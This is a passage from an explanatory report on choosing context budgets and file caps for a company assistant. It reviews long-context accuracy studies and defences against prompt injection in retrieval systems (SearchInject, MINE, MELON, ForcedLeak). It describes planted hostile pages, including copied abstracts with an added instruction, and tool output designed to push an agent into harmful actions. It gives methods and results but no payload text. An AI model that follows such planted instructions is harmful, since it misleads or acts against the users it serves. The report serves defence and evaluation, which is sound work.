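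Du and colleagues concluded that length itself harms performance. Their strongest evidence was an experiment that hid the filler from the model but kept the position numbers, so the facts and the question stayed far apart. Yinuo Liu's *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this interpretation. When a small Qwen model had to find a code in 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler this way lowered accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Hiding the filler may confuse a model because its training never included such gaps.

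In Liu's account, the damage comes from text that resembles the answer. A model gives each token a score for its relevance to the question and divides its attention accordingly. The share that goes to the evidence is

e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)),

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sum covers everything else. Suppose the evidence has a weight e^(s*) of 1. Ten thousand tokens of filler with a weight of 0.00001 each add 0.1 to the denominator, which leaves the evidence with 91% of the attention. A single rival statement with a weight of 1 reduces its share to half.

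In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models found the right code at least 97% of the time when no other statement gave a different code for the same item. When at least one statement did, accuracy fell to between 25% and 52%. The share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' errors, while length explained at most 8%. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with 50 distracting statements in every prompt. Accuracy fell by about a third when one of them was made easy to confuse with the evidence, and by about two thirds when two were.

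Both experiments used artificial retrieval tasks, and Liu's models had at most 3 billion parameters. Adding white space also worsened one of Liu's models' performance on multiple-choice questions, so length may still affect reasoning. For the company assistant, though, the results suggest deleting last year's travel policy before reducing the number of chunks. Two different hotel allowances can fit within a budget of 2,500 tokens, and a file-size cap would allow both versions of the policy.

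On more realistic material, longer contexts usually lowered accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points. Four of the 11 models also tested at 200,000 tokens show how much the pattern varied.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% | 88% | 83% |
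| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% | 64% | 62% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86% | 83% | 57% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% | 86% | 38% |

Among the models that declined between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 lost the least, but it then dropped by 26 points. An operator who tests a model at one length can't safely assume that it will behave the same way at a longer one.

These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may tolerate more text. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over networks of linked facts, found no significant change from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens in either of two recent models. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 71% to 60%, a drop that could be chance but would matter if real. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three other current models lost accuracy beyond just 16,000 tokens: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options.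 Jev scored 93.5% on examples of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on examples of around 20,000, but the longer examples were different ones and may simply have been harder.

### Tasks that need more text

A small budget stops helping when the answer depends on several passages, because it may exclude one of them. Banerjee and colleagues measured this on news questions that each required two to four facts from different articles. Their system retrieved ten chunks of 256 tokens, about the same as the company assistant's 2,500 tokens. It found at least one of the facts for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%.

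They also gave three models the complete source articles mixed with 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total, and asked the same 50 questions.

| Model | Ten retrieved chunks | Complete articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The comparison favours the complete articles because the researchers made sure the right ones were included, while retrieval had to find them among 609. Raising the number of chunks to 200 made the two contexts nearly the same size but did not close the gap.

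Hamilton and colleagues made a similar comparison with questions about the three machines, using the small models GPT-5.4 mini and nano. The models answered 73.1% of questions correctly with all three full manuals in the prompt and 65.4% with retrieval by meaning, a statistically significant difference. Including the full manuals did not make answers significantly slower, but it cost 26 times as much, about 12 cents per question instead of half a cent. Each additional correct answer cost about $1.50, which is cheap for a question about an emergency stop but expensive for one about where to find a form.

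Questions that combine facts from several documents most need a large context budget, but they are also the ones that irrelevant text harms most. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, accuracy fell fastest on these questions as the context grew. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, one Qwen model fell from 93% to 61% on them, but only from 93% to 82% on questions about single facts. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) likewise found that irrelevant text did much more damage on HotpotQA, where an answer combines several passages, than on SQuAD, where one passage is enough.

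Better selection can sometimes shorten the context without losing the answer. *EAR* (2026) replaced ordinary chunks with passages built around the people, places and things named in a text. With eight passages per question, this shortened the context by 40%, from 1,776 words to 1,062, with no significant change in accuracy on any of the three models tested. A fixed 40% cut would have removed text regardless of its content.

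### SearchInject: withholding pages by content

A filter that judges content can keep out a short hostile page and admit a long honest one. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built one for systems that search documents before answering. It gives each page three scores: r for its relevance to the question, a for signs that somebody wrote it to rank highly, and i for wording that resembles an instruction. It combines them into a risk score,

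1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir))),

where b and the β values come from training. The two products let suspicious features count differently on a highly relevant page. If the risk exceeds 0.974, the system withholds the page and moves on to the next one in the ranking, until it has ten pages or has checked 100. The model therefore normally receives as many pages as before.

Zhou and colleagues tested 300 scientific claims against a collection of 5,183 abstracts. For each claim, they planted four kinds of hostile page: ones that repeated the search terms in the title, ones that opened with a tailored summary, ones that copied a genuine abstract and added an instruction, and ones that hid search terms in metadata. The table shows how often the hostile page was among the ten the model would read.

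| Search method | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 94.1% | 15.8% |
| Latent semantic analysis, which matches related terms | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% |

The filter hardly affected the ranking of honest pages. On a clean collection, it lowered NDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, by at most 0.0018. NDCG@10 adds up the relevant results in the top ten, dividing each by log₂(rank + 1), so a relevant page counts 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. It then compares the total with that of the best possible order. The filter withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results, slightly above its 0.5% target. At 0.6% per chunk, about 3% of the company's questions would lose one of their five chunks, and the next chunk in the ranking would replace it.

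Both kinds of evidence seem necessary. Checking only for signs of search manipulation reduced exposure about as much, but lowered the ranking measure by 0.11. Checking only for instructions barely harmed the ranking but left exposure at 42%. A length cap would do little against the copied abstracts, because a genuine abstract with one added instruction is no longer than many legitimate pages.

The results may overstate the protection against a real attacker. The filter was trained on all four kinds of hostile page used in the test, and no attacker adapted to it. Payloads phrased as questions got through far more often, and one type still reached the top ten half the time. The experiment also did not include the embedding models that most retrieval systems now use.

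Most importantly, the experiment measured exposure, which does not always lead to a successful attack. In a follow-up with 104 hostile pages, the filter removed 83 from the context. But even without the filter, the pages caused no confirmed hijack of the two small models that read them, so Zhou and colleagues could not estimate how many successful attacks the filter would prevent.

Results for MINE, which selects relevant spans of text, allow a more direct comparison because its developers also counted successful attacks. On short contexts containing an attack, Llama-3.1-70B answered 92% of questions correctly when MINE chose five spans, compared with 84% when a simple ranking chose them. Phan and colleagues also found that fewer attacks succeeded with MINE. On documents with no attack, MINE lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. It works less well on code and tables, which its sentence splitter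 may not divide properly, and a travel policy usually lists its allowances in a table.

Other content checks wrongly flag more harmless inputs. The three-layer defence of Ahmed and colleagues flagged 4.8% of them. That is close to the 5% of files that a 95th-percentile cap rejects, but the defence's errors don't systematically affect the longest documents.

### Restricting what the system may do

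Operators can limit the consequences of hostile text even after it reaches the model. A system might let the model read any document but require approval before it sends an email, or block actions that don't follow from the user's request. Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak, for example, restricted where the agent could send data.

MELON, one of the defences that Phan and colleagues compared, checks the source of an action by running the model again with the user's request hidden. If the model attempts the same action, the instruction must have come from the retrieved text, and the system blocks the action. Their test used 510 cases in which text returned by a tool was designed to make an agent take a harmful action. The table shows how often the agent took that action, averaged over five styles of attack and counting only runs with readable output.

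| Defence | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| Request repeated after the text | 33.6% | 12.0% |
| MELON | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| MINE | 0.1% | 2.1% |

MELON did not shorten the hostile text, and over 99% of its runs still had readable output. But the test did not measure whether the agent finished the user's own task, so it is unclear how much MELON hinders users.

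MELON was much less useful for answering questions. On short documents containing an attack, Llama-3.1-70B answered 39% of questions correctly without a defence and 30% with MELON. An agent can continue with the rest of its work when one action is blocked, but an employee who asked a question gets no response if the answer is blocked.

The company assistant can't send emails or run commands, so the operator has already imposed the strictest form of this control. A planted document can still make the assistant quote a false hotel allowance, which no restriction on tools will prevent. If the company later lets the assistant book hotels, the company could require employees to confirm the hotel and price before each booking. This would take a few seconds and work the same way whether the payload was 50 tokens or 5,000.

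### Choosing a cap

A company that wants a cap can start with the length of the documents its staff need, then check whether its detectors can handle that much text and whether it can afford to process it. If it starts with a round number and waits for complaints, it will probably miss the people who cut their files to fit without telling anyone. Anthropic also put users' needs first when it kept long context windows despite many-shot jailbreaking.

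1. **Measure the files.** Extract the text of every file in the store and count the tokens. Look at the longest files by hand and note which tasks depend on them. In the running example, the travel policy may reach 90,000 tokens, so a cap of 100,000 tokens of extracted text would admit it. The 10 MB limit can stay as a separate protection for the server.

2. **Measure the prompts.** Count how many messages reach the limit of the prompt box and what they contain. If most are pasted emails, a button for attaching text may serve staff better than a larger box.

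3. **Find the context budget that the tasks need.** Collect real questions, including some that need several passages, and run them with 3, 5, 10 and 20 chunks. Score the two kinds of question separately, because an average can hide a loss on the harder ones. With 100 questions and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so small differences need a larger test.

4. **Check detector coverage.** Make sure that the detector reads every retrieved chunk in full, in overlapping pieces if necessary.

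5. **Calculate the cost.** With q questions a month, an input price of a per token and M dollars a month for retrieved text, the company can afford a budget of at most M / (a × q) tokens per question. For 10,000 questions at $3 per million tokens, $150 a month pays for 5,000 tokens, or ten chunks. File size hardly matters here, because indexing is so cheap.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose the tests show that questions with several parts need ten chunks, but the company's detection service accepts only 10,000 characters of documents per call, or about five chunks. Cutting the budget to five would leave these questions with half the chunks they need. The company can instead send the chunks in two calls, and pay for the second only when a question needs more than five chunks.

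The system should reject oversized files with a message that gives the limit, the file's length and a person who can grant an exception. The company should log these rejections by department and task to see whether the cap is keeping out stray archives or documents that people need. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the chunk length or the detector, since each change can shift the point at which more text starts to do harm.
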